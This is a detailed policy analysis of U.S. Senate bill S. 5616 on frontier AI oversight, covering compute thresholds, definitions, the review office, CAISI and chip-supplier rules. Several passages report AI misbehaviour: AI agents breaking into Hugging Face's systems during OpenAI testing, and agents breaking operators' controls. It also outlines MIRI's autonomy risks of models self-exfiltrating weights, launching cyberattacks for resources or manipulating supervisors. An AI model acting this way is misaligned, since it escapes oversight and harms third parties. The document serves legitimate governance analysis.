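The best argument for a compute threshold is still that a developer can apply it before training starts. MIRI (2024) accepted this in its comments on the framework, although it would have preferred thresholds based on what a model can do. Executive Order 14409 now uses a classified benchmark, but a developer can't run a benchmark before the model exists. A law that imposes security standards during training needs some other trigger, and compute is the obvious candidate. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes much the same case, calling thresholds an easy but imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

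A high threshold also spares small firms, which fits the bill's stated aim of not barring new entrants. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million and took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. At the same price per operation, reaching the bill's threshold would cost about $100 million. Hardware improvements will lower that cost, but a start-up or university lab training its own model won't reach the threshold by accident.

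Critics of compute thresholds mostly dispute that compute measures risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who called the relationship between the two "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds shortsighted. A defender of the bill can accept that the relationship is uncertain, because S. 5616 uses compute to decide which models its duties apply to, and a prohibition still depends on a review of the model itself. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to follow the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards, report on both, run the evaluation and perhaps accept some delay, but could still release the model. *Beyond Training* similarly calls thresholds in general a useful pre-screen for models that may be highly capable.

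But a pre-screen needs a way to deal with the cases it misses, and the bill has none. If the AI Safety Institute had tested a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and found that it gave excellent advice on nerve agents, the Office would have had no power to prohibit its release. A short clause letting the Under Secretary extend the bill to a model below the compute threshold, on evidence of CBRN or cyber capability, would solve much of this problem without burdening every small developer.

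### Who could change the number

Under the bill, Commerce must recommend to Congress every two years how to update the definition, based on models' capabilities to pose CBRN and cyber risks. The paragraph that requires this is headed "Alternate definition" but contains no alternate definition. The main definition begins with an exception for whatever that paragraph provides, so the exception has no effect. The heading and the exception may come from an earlier version that let Commerce change the threshold itself, but no earlier version is public. In the introduced text, only a new law could change the threshold.

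*The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the slowest rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model after two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. At the fastest, it would need only about 3 × 10^22, hundreds of times less than GPT-4 used. The fastest rate probably won't last two years, but even the slowest would put the threshold out of date by the time Commerce makes its first recommendation. The paper also warns that if the trend continues, developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much then, because no one would know which developers to apply it to.

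Congress would also get conflicting advice on the compute threshold. As more models exceed 10^26 operations, raising the threshold would let the Office concentrate on the most advanced ones. But the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, so the threshold would have to be lowered to keep covering the same capabilities. The bill tells Commerce to base its recommendations on capabilities, which favors lowering the threshold. More than 200 models could already exceed the existing threshold by 2030, and lowering it would make the Office's caseload far larger.

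### Who counts as a developer

The $100 million barrier protects only firms that build models from scratch. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a developer is any person, including an individual, who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually to adapt it to a particular job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. For many small projects it takes far less.

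If a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a hospital fine-tunes a copy on its own records to draft discharge notes, the hospital becomes the developer of a covered model. It must follow the Office's red-teaming standards and the cybersecurity standards for protecting weights, even though anyone can download nearly the same weights from the original company. If it offers its version to another hospital, it must also run the pre-release evaluation and notify the Under Secretary. The same rules would apply to a graduate student who fine-tuned a copy.

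A fine-tuner could create a covered model without knowing it. If training the original model took 9.95 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuning adds 10^24, the total exceeds the bill's threshold. The fine-tuner would need the original developer's exact figure to know this, and few developers publish one.

The Office should worry about a person who strips the refusals out of a powerful open model and publishes the result, so there is good reason to cover some fine-tuners. But the bill mistakenly treats that person and the hospital alike. It could instead cover only changes that significantly affect a model's risk. According to Epoch, discussions of how to implement the European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, were moving toward this approach in 2025.

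The problem was hypothetical when the sponsors wrote the bill. It may still be hypothetical for open models, since no open-weight model is reliably known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. It could arise sooner with closed models, when a company lets customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's machines. Each customer is then arguably a developer with a duty to secure weights it does not hold.

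### What counts as a release

Most of the U.S. Senate bill's force depends on its definition of "deploy", which is a developer's action to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a covered model "outside the custody of the developer". The definition expressly includes open release. Because only a developer can deploy a model, the term doesn't cover a cloud company that hosts someone else's unaltered model or a thief who posts stolen weights online.

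The definition of deployment is unclear for chatbots, which are how most people use these models. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and users only send questions and receive answers. If "outside the custody" describes the model, the developer hasn't deployed it, because it never left custody. If the phrase describes the people getting access, the developer deploys the model as soon as the first customer logs in. The second reading is much more likely to succeed. The sponsors wanted a check on the most powerful models before the public could use them, and the words "otherwise provide access" would add little if they excluded the ordinary way of providing it. Still, ten years in prison can depend on this definition, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

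Before a release, a developer may give independent researchers early access to a model so that they can look for dangers it has missed. Under the broader reading, this would count as deployment because the researchers are outside the company. The developer would have to finish its own evaluation and notify the Under Secretary before any outsider could help with the testing, which is the wrong order. The bill has no exception for outside testers or for a trial with a handful of customers. An exception for access under contract for testing would have been easy to write.

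The bill also doesn't say whether each new version of a model is a new deployment, though companies often revise models after release. It defines a covered model as a "type" of model, which may mean that minor revisions belong to a type the Office has already reviewed. A developer could try to apply the same reading to an update that adds a major new capability.

### Use inside the company

Using a model in-house doesn't count as deploying it under any reading of the bill, so a company could train a model far above the threshold, use it internally to write code and run experiments, and never have to submit it for review.

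This probably seemed reasonable in 2024, on the assumption that a model can't help a terrorist if the public can't reach it. MIRI had already objected to that assumption in its letter on the framework, arguing that some risks come from the model's own behavior, which can cause harm during training or internal testing. It wanted evaluations from the training stage onward.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. No customer had asked for the intrusion, which happened during OpenAI's own testing, so it is a fairly direct example of what the bill would have covered.

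The Under Secretary would have had no release to prohibit, because OpenAI was not seeking to deploy anything by running the test and so would have owed the Office no evaluation or notice. Any help from the cybersecurity standards would have been incidental, since they are meant to stop outsiders from getting at the weights and other sensitive information, although some of the same barriers may also keep an agent from getting out.

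The red-teaming standards come closest to covering a break-in by a model under test. They may include methods to reduce cyber risks from a covered model during its "development and training", and such a break-in is a cyber risk in the ordinary sense. The Office could have required developers to isolate these tests from the internet, and a company that ignored the rule would have faced the daily fine. This would have worked only if the Office had anticipated the danger and a court had agreed that an unreleased model was "accessible to users". The bill also doesn't require incident reporting, so the Office might have had to rely on news reports to learn about the break-in.

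### Five risks and no others

The bill limits each step of the review to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The red-teaming standards may not address other risks, the Under Secretary may not require developers to test for them, and a prohibition must be based on at least one of the five. The bill would therefore allow the sale of a model that was very good at financial fraud or political manipulation, unless the model's methods amounted to a cyber risk.

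The Office could study risks that it could not regulate. Within three years of enactment, and at least every two years after that, the Under Secretary would have to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" from advanced AI and report to Congress. If the Office believed another danger was more serious than all five listed risks, it could recommend a change in the law and continue testing for those five.

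MIRI's main recommendation was to add what it called model autonomy, the risk that a model acts harmfully without anyone intending it to, even when every user is careful. In MIRI's examples, a model could launch a cyberattack to get resources or information, copy its own weights to another location, or manipulate the people in charge of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test for these behaviors. The sponsors had left out the part of Biden's order that dealt with models evading human control.

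Some of the risks on MIRI's list still fit within the bill. A cyberattack is a cyber risk whether a person or a model starts it, and a model that copies itself out of a company's network has arguably breached that network's security. A model manipulating its supervisor is harder to include. The pre-release evaluation would suit all three badly because its baseline is what a person could do without the model. That baseline is useful for testing whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen, but it is little help in predicting what a model might do on its own.

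The sponsors had good reasons to keep the list short. Government specialists understand these weapons, and some of what they know is classified, so the Office could offer knowledge that a company's own testers lack. It would have no such advantage on misinformation or bias, and letting a federal official decide which models may discuss politics would raise obvious free-speech problems. A short list also lets developers know what the test covers, and it probably helped two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent agree on one text.

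Another reason for the limit was the state of the science. MIRI conceded that testing for autonomy is much harder than testing for misuse. A misuse test measures what a person can get a model to do, while an autonomy test has to establish everything the model might do. MIRI thought developers would need significant new research before they could show that they understood that full range. In 2024, a compulsory test might have produced reassuring results that meant very little. That is a reason to be modest about what a test can prove, but a weaker reason to forbid the Office from requiring one, because the statutory limit would remain after the science improved.

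The Hugging Face break-in suggests that the bill's definition of "deploy" is a bigger problem than its list of risks. The break-in was a cyber incident, a type of harm the bill already covered. The Office would have lacked authority mainly because the models were still internal to OpenAI. Adding loss of control as a sixth risk without changing the definition would not have let the Under Secretary review those models before the test. A requirement to evaluate covered models before extensive internal use would have applied to them, even without a sixth risk.

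## The review office inside the Department of Commerce

Broader definitions would have meant more work for the Office, which Commerce would have had to build from nothing. Section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill gives it four purposes: to oversee CBRN and cyber risks from covered models, to lead other agencies in carrying out the act, to evaluate models for compliance, and to study unforeseen risks and report on them to Congress. The sponsors chose Commerce from the framework's four options for where to place this work. The department exists largely to promote American business, but it also regulates it through its export-control bureau, which already blocks sales that American companies would like to make.

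### Staff and money

The bill requires only that the Under Secretary have "experience and expertise in national security", so a retired general who knew nothing about AI would qualify and a leading AI researcher might not. This can be defended because the Office's hardest decisions would be about weapons, and the bill requires its staff to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Chemical weapons are one of the five risks, but the list omits chemistry, which the Under Secretary could add.

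Eight agencies would each have to lend the Office at least one employee for a year or more:

- the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services
- the Bureau of Industry and Security and NIST
- the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear stockpile
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Security Agency

The President could add others. Eight people would be enough to give the Office a contact in each agency, but too few to do much of the reviewing. A one-year stay is also short, because a scientist who arrived on the Office's first day could be due back at a national laboratory about six months after the Office had to finish its standards.

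The Under Secretary would hire everyone else, including up to 50 people exempt from title 5, the part of federal law that governs civil-service hiring, pay and dismissal. The Office could also employ as many ordinary civil servants as its budget allowed. The exemption would let the Office hire faster and pay more than the usual government salary, which it would need to do to compete with AI companies for staff. But the exemption also covers dismissal, so an Under Secretary who disliked a specialist's findings could fire that specialist more easily.

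It isn't clear how long the Office's money was meant to last. Section 10 authorizes $50 million "to carry out this Act" without specifying a year, so Congress could treat it as a single sum. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately. If each exempt specialist cost $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, 50 of them would cost $15 million a year. A single $50 million would pay for them for three years and four months, with nothing left for other staff, computers or secure rooms for classified work. If the Office received $50 million every year, it would have $35 million a year left for those other expenses.

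### The first year

If the bill had become law on January 1, 2025, these would have been the latest permitted dates:

| Latest date | What is due |
| --- | --- |
| June 30, 2025 (180 days after enactment) | Commerce establishes the Office |
| December 27, 2025 (180 days after that) | Organization chart and mission statement |
| January 1, 2026 (one year after enactment) | Reporting procedures; customer-check and red-teaming standards; the pre-release evaluation; rubrics for grading it; regulations |
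| June 30, 2026 (one year after the Office opens) | Report on the Office's activities and challenges |
| January 1, 2028 (three years after enactment) | First study of unforeseen risks |

An Office that opened on the last permitted day would have had 185 days to write almost all of its rules. It could have waited until five days before those rules were due to send Congress its first organization chart. The bill sets no deadline for appointing the Under Secretary, who is responsible for nearly everything in the January 2026 row.

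Before issuing regulations, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments. The sponsors had given the public a month to comment on a two-page outline. With a 60-day comment period for the regulations, the Office would have had 125 days left to hire staff, draft the rules, consult other agencies and answer the comments.

A recent example suggests that this was too little time. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and on October 16 it published ten practices for handling them, written with CISA and the National Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices are voluntary and borrow from existing NIST guidance. Three established agencies therefore took about five months to get from a workshop to one non-binding document, while S. 5616 would have given a new office about six months to write several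 binding ones, including a test that had no agreed method. The office might have met the deadline by copying existing guidance, but probably not with a test good enough to justify prohibiting a release.

Agencies often miss deadlines set by Congress, and the bill has no penalty for missing its deadlines. But delay would have mattered more here than in a licensing system. The Under Secretary can prohibit a release only after a review that uses the rubrics, and the rubrics are for grading an evaluation that the Office has to design first. Until the evaluation and rubrics existed, developers could have released their models unreviewed. The sponsors could have required developers to submit their own test results in the meantime, as Biden's order did while NIST was preparing its red-teaming guidance.

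The bill would have CISA write the cybersecurity standards but sets no deadline for doing so, even though the Office must have procedures ready within a year for companies to report that they are following the standards.

### The regulator and its technical adviser

The AI Safety Institute was already testing models when the sponsors wrote the bill, but the bill leaves it at NIST and gives it no part in the reviews. Under section 6, NIST's director "may" use the institute to offer the Office and developers technical assistance, best practices and ways of reducing the five risks. FedScoop, relying on the sponsors' release, reported that the bill would require the Office to collaborate with the institute, but the text instead requires it to coordinate with NIST on several tasks, including the red-teaming standards. The director could keep the institute's testers on other projects and would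 only have to report to Congress on how much help the institute had given.

There is a good argument for keeping the institute separate from the review office. A company that suspects its unfinished model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen would benefit from asking a government biologist early, but it may hesitate if the biologist works for the official who can block the release. A separate institute can also revise its test methods whenever the science changes, without waiting for new regulations.

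Few people can review frontier models, and the Office and the institute would compete to hire them. The reviewers might also know less about a model than the institute's staff, who may have tested it for months. Nothing in the bill prevents the same staff from helping a company repair its safeguards and later advising the Office on whether the repairs were good enough. The bill also doesn't specify whether the institute may tell the Office what it learned from the company, so a cautious company would assume that it might.

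The bill therefore has the drawbacks of separating the Office from the institute without securing the main benefit, which is candor. It would have worked better if it had required the institute to help the Office and set rules on what the institute could pass along. It should also have established the institute in law. The institute existed only by executive action, so Commerce could have closed it while the Office still relied on its advice.

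### What Commerce has now

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give Commerce's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results that November and December. In June 2025, Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Its new mandate emphasized cyber, biological and chemical risks and included assessing foreign models. That fall, CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than leading American ones.

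CAISI's subject matter is close to the Office's, and it has had some of the same partners. In November 2024, a month before Romney introduced the bill, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, including the National Security Agency, CISA and ten national laboratories. The taskforce included most of the eight agencies listed in the bill, and setting it up required no new law. But TRAINS has no power over developers, and a department can leave when its priorities change, whereas the bill would have required all eight agencies to take part.

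By late 2026, CAISI was in poor shape, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The bill's $50 million would provide the same annual amount if it had to last five years. CAISI's new director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Other staff have left too. CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Outsiders can't easily tell how much testing CAISI still does or how active TRAINS is.

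After President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

It still produces useful technical work. It developed the October practices, which deal with agents that take significant actions without instruction and break their operators' controls, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices advise developers to expect agents to find weaknesses in their surroundings, and to start or resume a test only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the precautions. This is the kind of expertise the sponsors wanted from the technical adviser, but there is no regulator to turn it into a requirement.

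Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more money and attention.

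The bill would have given only partial protection against this kind of pressure. The Under Secretary would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so a President could dismiss one for prohibiting a favored company's model. Senate confirmation makes a replacement slower and more public, though it can also leave the post empty. The stronger safeguard is the requirement that the Office report to Congress every year on the number and outcomes of its reviews. An administration couldn't stop those reports as easily as CAISI stopped publishing, but they need not include the findings on any particular model.

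### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different structure in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would write CAISI into law and have it license private organizations to audit the largest AI developers.

The draft uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but its audits apply only to developers whose gross revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This exempts the hospital that fine-tunes an open model from audits. The draft fixes two other problems with S. 5616 by not treating outside testers' access to a model as deployment and by requiring developers to manage the risks of models they use internally.

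Each large developer would publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, then hire a licensed auditor every six months. The auditor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report to CAISI's director on whether the company followed its framework, whether the framework was adequate and what needed fixing. The company would then have 30 days to send the director its response, with the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was enough. The director could order extra audits or refer a case to the Attorney General.

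| | CAISI in late 2026 | S. 5616 | House draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Permanent statute | Statute that expires after three years |
| Head | Acting director | Senate-confirmed Under Secretary | Director chosen by the Commerce Secretary |
| Money | $10 million a year | $50 million, no year stated | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Who examines the developer | CAISI, if the developer agrees | The developer tests; the Office reviews | Licensed private auditors |
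| Express power to prohibit a release | No | Yes | No |

Private auditors answer MIRI's objection to companies grading themselves, and they spare the government from hiring hundreds of specialists. They would also have firmer rights than today's outside evaluators, whose access AI companies can limit or end. But the developer would choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The draft tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the license. However, the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, says that auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so victims couldn't sue an auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

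Auditors may also lack the knowledge they need. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants the National Security Agency to review models, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace government reviews. This objection is serious for nuclear and biological weapons, because the facts needed to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous may be classified. It applies less to a company's internal controls, which an auditor can check without classified information. A sensible law could have private auditors check those controls and government staff assess the weapons risks.

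The draft's standard for acceptable risk is hard to apply. A developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model worth $1 billion to society would pass even with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, because the expected loss is $500 million. The bill's test of "insufficiently mitigated" risk is vaguer, but it doesn't suggest that a developer can offset a possible catastrophe with benefits such as profits and convenience.

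The draft also makes CAISI both adviser and regulator. To encourage companies to talk to CAISI, it bars any government from using the information they share to regulate the activity that information describes. But it also requires CAISI to refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General. The ban covers information from private organizations able to "develop or evaluate" advanced AI, which may include the auditors. A company facing a penalty could therefore argue that the government had no right to use the audit report. The draft needs an explicit exception for audits.

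The draft's timetable is nearly as tight as the bill's. Commerce would have 60 days to establish CAISI and another three months to appoint a director. That would leave about seven months to write licensing rules and license some auditors before developers must hire them. CAISI would also have 27 lettered duties, including work on labeling AI-generated content and a list of occupations that need training. But the draft funds these duties much better than S. 5616 funds the Office, partly by letting CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. It also sets no limit on the number of technical experts CAISI can hire outside the usual rules.

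The draft got a mixed reception. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, an industry group, welcomed several provisions, mostly on research and standards. The House Democrats' AI commission, which Gottheimer helps lead, said the draft fell short of "the enormity of the moment". Brad Carson, who had praised S. 5616, objected that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

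Obernolte and Trahan have since turned the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in November that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. The two sponsors may no longer want the same bill. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting, but on November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. A week later the outline still had no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

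## Reports on data centers and checks on chip and cloud customers

S. 5616 would also have placed duties on the companies that supply AI developers with computing power. Training a covered model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and a building full of chips is much harder to hide than a training run. The bill didn't require notice before training, so the Office would have needed a way to look for developers that had not come forward, and it could have used suppliers' reports to do this.

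### What data center owners would report

The U.S. Senate bill requires anyone who owns a "covered data center" to report its location and the owner's name. A covered data center is a set of machines in one place that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The owner doesn't have to report which chips the center contains, how much computing it can do or who rents it. Biden's order had required companies to report the total computing power of each large cluster, so the bill was weaker on this point than the policy already in force.

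The bill doesn't make clear who counts as the owner when a property company owns the building and an AI developer owns the chips inside. It defines a data center as a set of machines, which suggests that the developer should report, but it requires the name of the owner "of the facility", which suggests the property company. The Office could have settled this in its reporting procedures.

The definition also mentions machines with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second "for training covered frontier artificial intelligence models". The word "including" comes before this phrase, so fast connections and training seem to be examples, not conditions. A center that only ran finished models for customers would then have to report too. This is probably good, since its owner could later use the same machines for training.

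### How many chips that is

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^20 takes about 100,000 of them. The chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The rate Nvidia advertises doubles again for calculations with "sparsity", in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. The bill doesn't specify which rate to use.

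| Rate used | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed to reach 10^20 | Days to perform 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | 29 |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | 58 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 116 |

The last column assumes that the center trains with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of its maximum speed, even if its owner used a different rate to decide whether to report.

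A company with 60,000 H100s could use the 16-bit rate and report nothing, while the Office could use the 8-bit rate and fine it. The bill's phrase "theoretical maximum" supports the Office's choice, and arguably even supports counting sparsity. Commerce had already addressed part of this problem in a reporting rule it proposed in September 2024 with the same threshold, which excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal still left open whether to use the 16-bit or 8-bit rate.

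Export controls use a measure that mostly avoids the problem. Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 16,000 at either 16-bit precision (1,000 × 16) or 8-bit precision (2,000 × 8). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a matching calculation by TechCrunch, that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. A threshold of 1.6 billion TPP in the bill would have meant 100,000 H100s at either precision.

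When Commerce proposed its September rule, it thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The leading developers have probably passed the data center threshold by a wide margin since then. Epoch's growth trend implies that the largest training run will use about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. To finish that run in 100 days at 40 percent of maximum speed, a developer would need chips with a combined maximum of about 7 × 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to 720,000 H100s. This estimate is based on a trend rather than a count of actual chips, and a developer might divide the chips among several sites.

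### What the reports would miss

A developer could avoid reporting by dividing its chips among sites, because the bill counts only machines that are "physically co-located". If it had 40,000 H100s in each of three states, no site would reach the threshold by the 16-bit count. Together, the three sites could perform 10^26 operations in about 24 days, or somewhat longer if the connections between them slowed the work. The September rule would have covered machines with fast enough connections and did not expressly require them to be in one place.

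A developer can also train a covered model in a data center below the reporting threshold by training for longer, because the threshold is a computing speed. About 32,000 H100s, less than a third of the reportable number, would be enough in 90 days.

The reporting requirement may not be enforceable for data centers abroad. The bill requires reports from "any person" who owns a covered data center and doesn't limit this to centers in the United States. But courts generally presume that a federal law applies only within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A Malaysian company with a data center in Malaysia would have a good argument that it doesn't have to report to the Office.

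The reports also wouldn't identify tenants, so the Office wouldn't know which of a cloud company's customers were training large models in its data centers. It could compare the list of owners with the list of developers already reporting to it, and an owner with 100,000 chips who was missing from the second list would be an obvious lead. But the bill gives it no express power to inspect a data center or demand a list of customers.

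### Checks on foreign customers

The bill's other requirement for suppliers does concern customers, but only foreign ones. Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue know-your-customer standards, which resemble the identity checks that banks perform. They would apply to sellers of certain chips and computers, and to "infrastructure-as-a-service" providers, the cloud companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. For each foreign customer, a supplier would have to collect at least:

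- the customer's name
- its internet address, where there is one
- the place where it will use the product
- its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it

The Under Secretary and the head of export controls could add to the list. Suppliers would have to keep this information, protect customers' private data, and identify and report potential customers or transactions that could threaten national security. They would also report to the Office on how they were following the standards. The bill doesn't require suppliers to turn away suspicious customers.

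The bill identifies the chips by their export-control codes. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips such as the H100, and 4A090 covers servers and other computers built around such chips. The bill also lists two older codes, 3A001 and 4A003, which include many other specialized chips and fast computers. The sponsors probably added these because they also cover some AI hardware. But the bill doesn't separate the AI hardware from the rest, so a company that sold fast signal converters for foreign radar equipment might have to follow AI safety standards.

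The cloud provision is even broader because it has no minimum size, while the framework limited its checks to large customers. Under the bill, a small hosting company that rented one web server to a bakery in Toronto would have to collect information on who owned the bakery. The Under Secretary could perhaps write lighter standards for small accounts, but the bill doesn't mention them.

The bill would miss some customers that its sponsors presumably meant to cover. Its definition of a "United States person" includes any company organized under American law and anyone in the United States. A Chinese AI company could therefore set up a subsidiary in Delaware and rent chips through it without a check, because the subsidiary would not count as foreign. The supplier would have to ask about beneficial owners only if the customer itself was foreign.

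Sales through intermediaries leave a bigger gap. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The trade publication eeNews Europe describes a deal through Indonesia that involved INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, and about $100 million worth of Nvidia systems. If a data center company in Singapore buys chips, the seller records that company's name and owners and lists Singapore as the place of use. Those records can be accurate even if someone in Shanghai is using every chip. The bill's standards could extend to the buyer's own customers only if the Under Secretary added them to the list.

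### The rules Commerce proposed in 2024

Commerce had dealt with both of these gaps in a proposed rule of January 2024, almost a year before Romney introduced the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to American cloud providers but not to chip sellers. It would have exempted a customer from the checks only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, so it would have covered a Delaware subsidiary with a Chinese owner. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to check their own customers. If a provider knew that a reseller had failed to do this and hadn't fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

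Providers would also have had to collect payment details, email addresses and phone numbers, keep the records for two years after an account closed, and certify their procedures to Commerce every year. If they knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, they would have had to report it. Commerce could have banned or restricted the accounts of particular foreign customers, or of customers in a particular country, for up to a year at a time, a power that has no equivalent in S. 5616.

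Some companies and groups that commented on an earlier version thought that skilled hackers would evade identity checks. Others warned that bans would lead foreign customers to move to foreign cloud companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the rule's aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the methods would be ineffective. The point about evasion is convincing for hackers, who may need only one cheap server and a stolen identity, but less so for large training runs. A covered model would cost a customer roughly $100 million to train and would occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks. A false name would not do much to hide the customer for that long, although using an intermediary might.

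The September 2024 proposal would have applied to developers and the owners of large clusters. Every quarter, companies would have had to tell Commerce about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new cluster above the threshold, that they planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. Unlike the bill, the proposal would have given Commerce notice before a large training run began. Commerce estimated that compliance would take all companies together only 5,000 hours a year, about the working time of two and a half employees.

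Commerce does not appear to have finalized either rule. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still lists both as proposals in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* and *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), though those entries are based on copies of the rules from 2024 and 2025.

When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction for the September rule and for the January rule's reports on AI training. The January rule's identity checks are based on a separate executive order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, so Commerce could in principle still finalize them.

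### The export rule of November 2026

Commerce instead turned to export controls. Guidance from 2025, described in Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, had warned exporters that they might need a license if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese customers. Commerce also considered requiring a permit to export AI chips anywhere in the world, but it withdrew the draft rule in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

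The rule it eventually issued took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company now needs a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to certain foreign companies. Those foreign companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under American arms restrictions, including China. The limit equals about 750 H100s, far below the bill's threshold for a data center. At 40 percent of maximum speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, though they could repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training in about a year.

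| | January 2024 proposal | S. 5616 | November 2026 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip sellers and cloud providers | Chip suppliers and data centers abroad |
| Whose identity matters | Customers that are foreign or have a foreign owner | Foreign customers | Customers based in, or with a parent in, the listed countries |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks | None | About 750 H100s |
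| Main consequence | Records, and reports on large training runs | Records, and reports on suspicious customers | License required |

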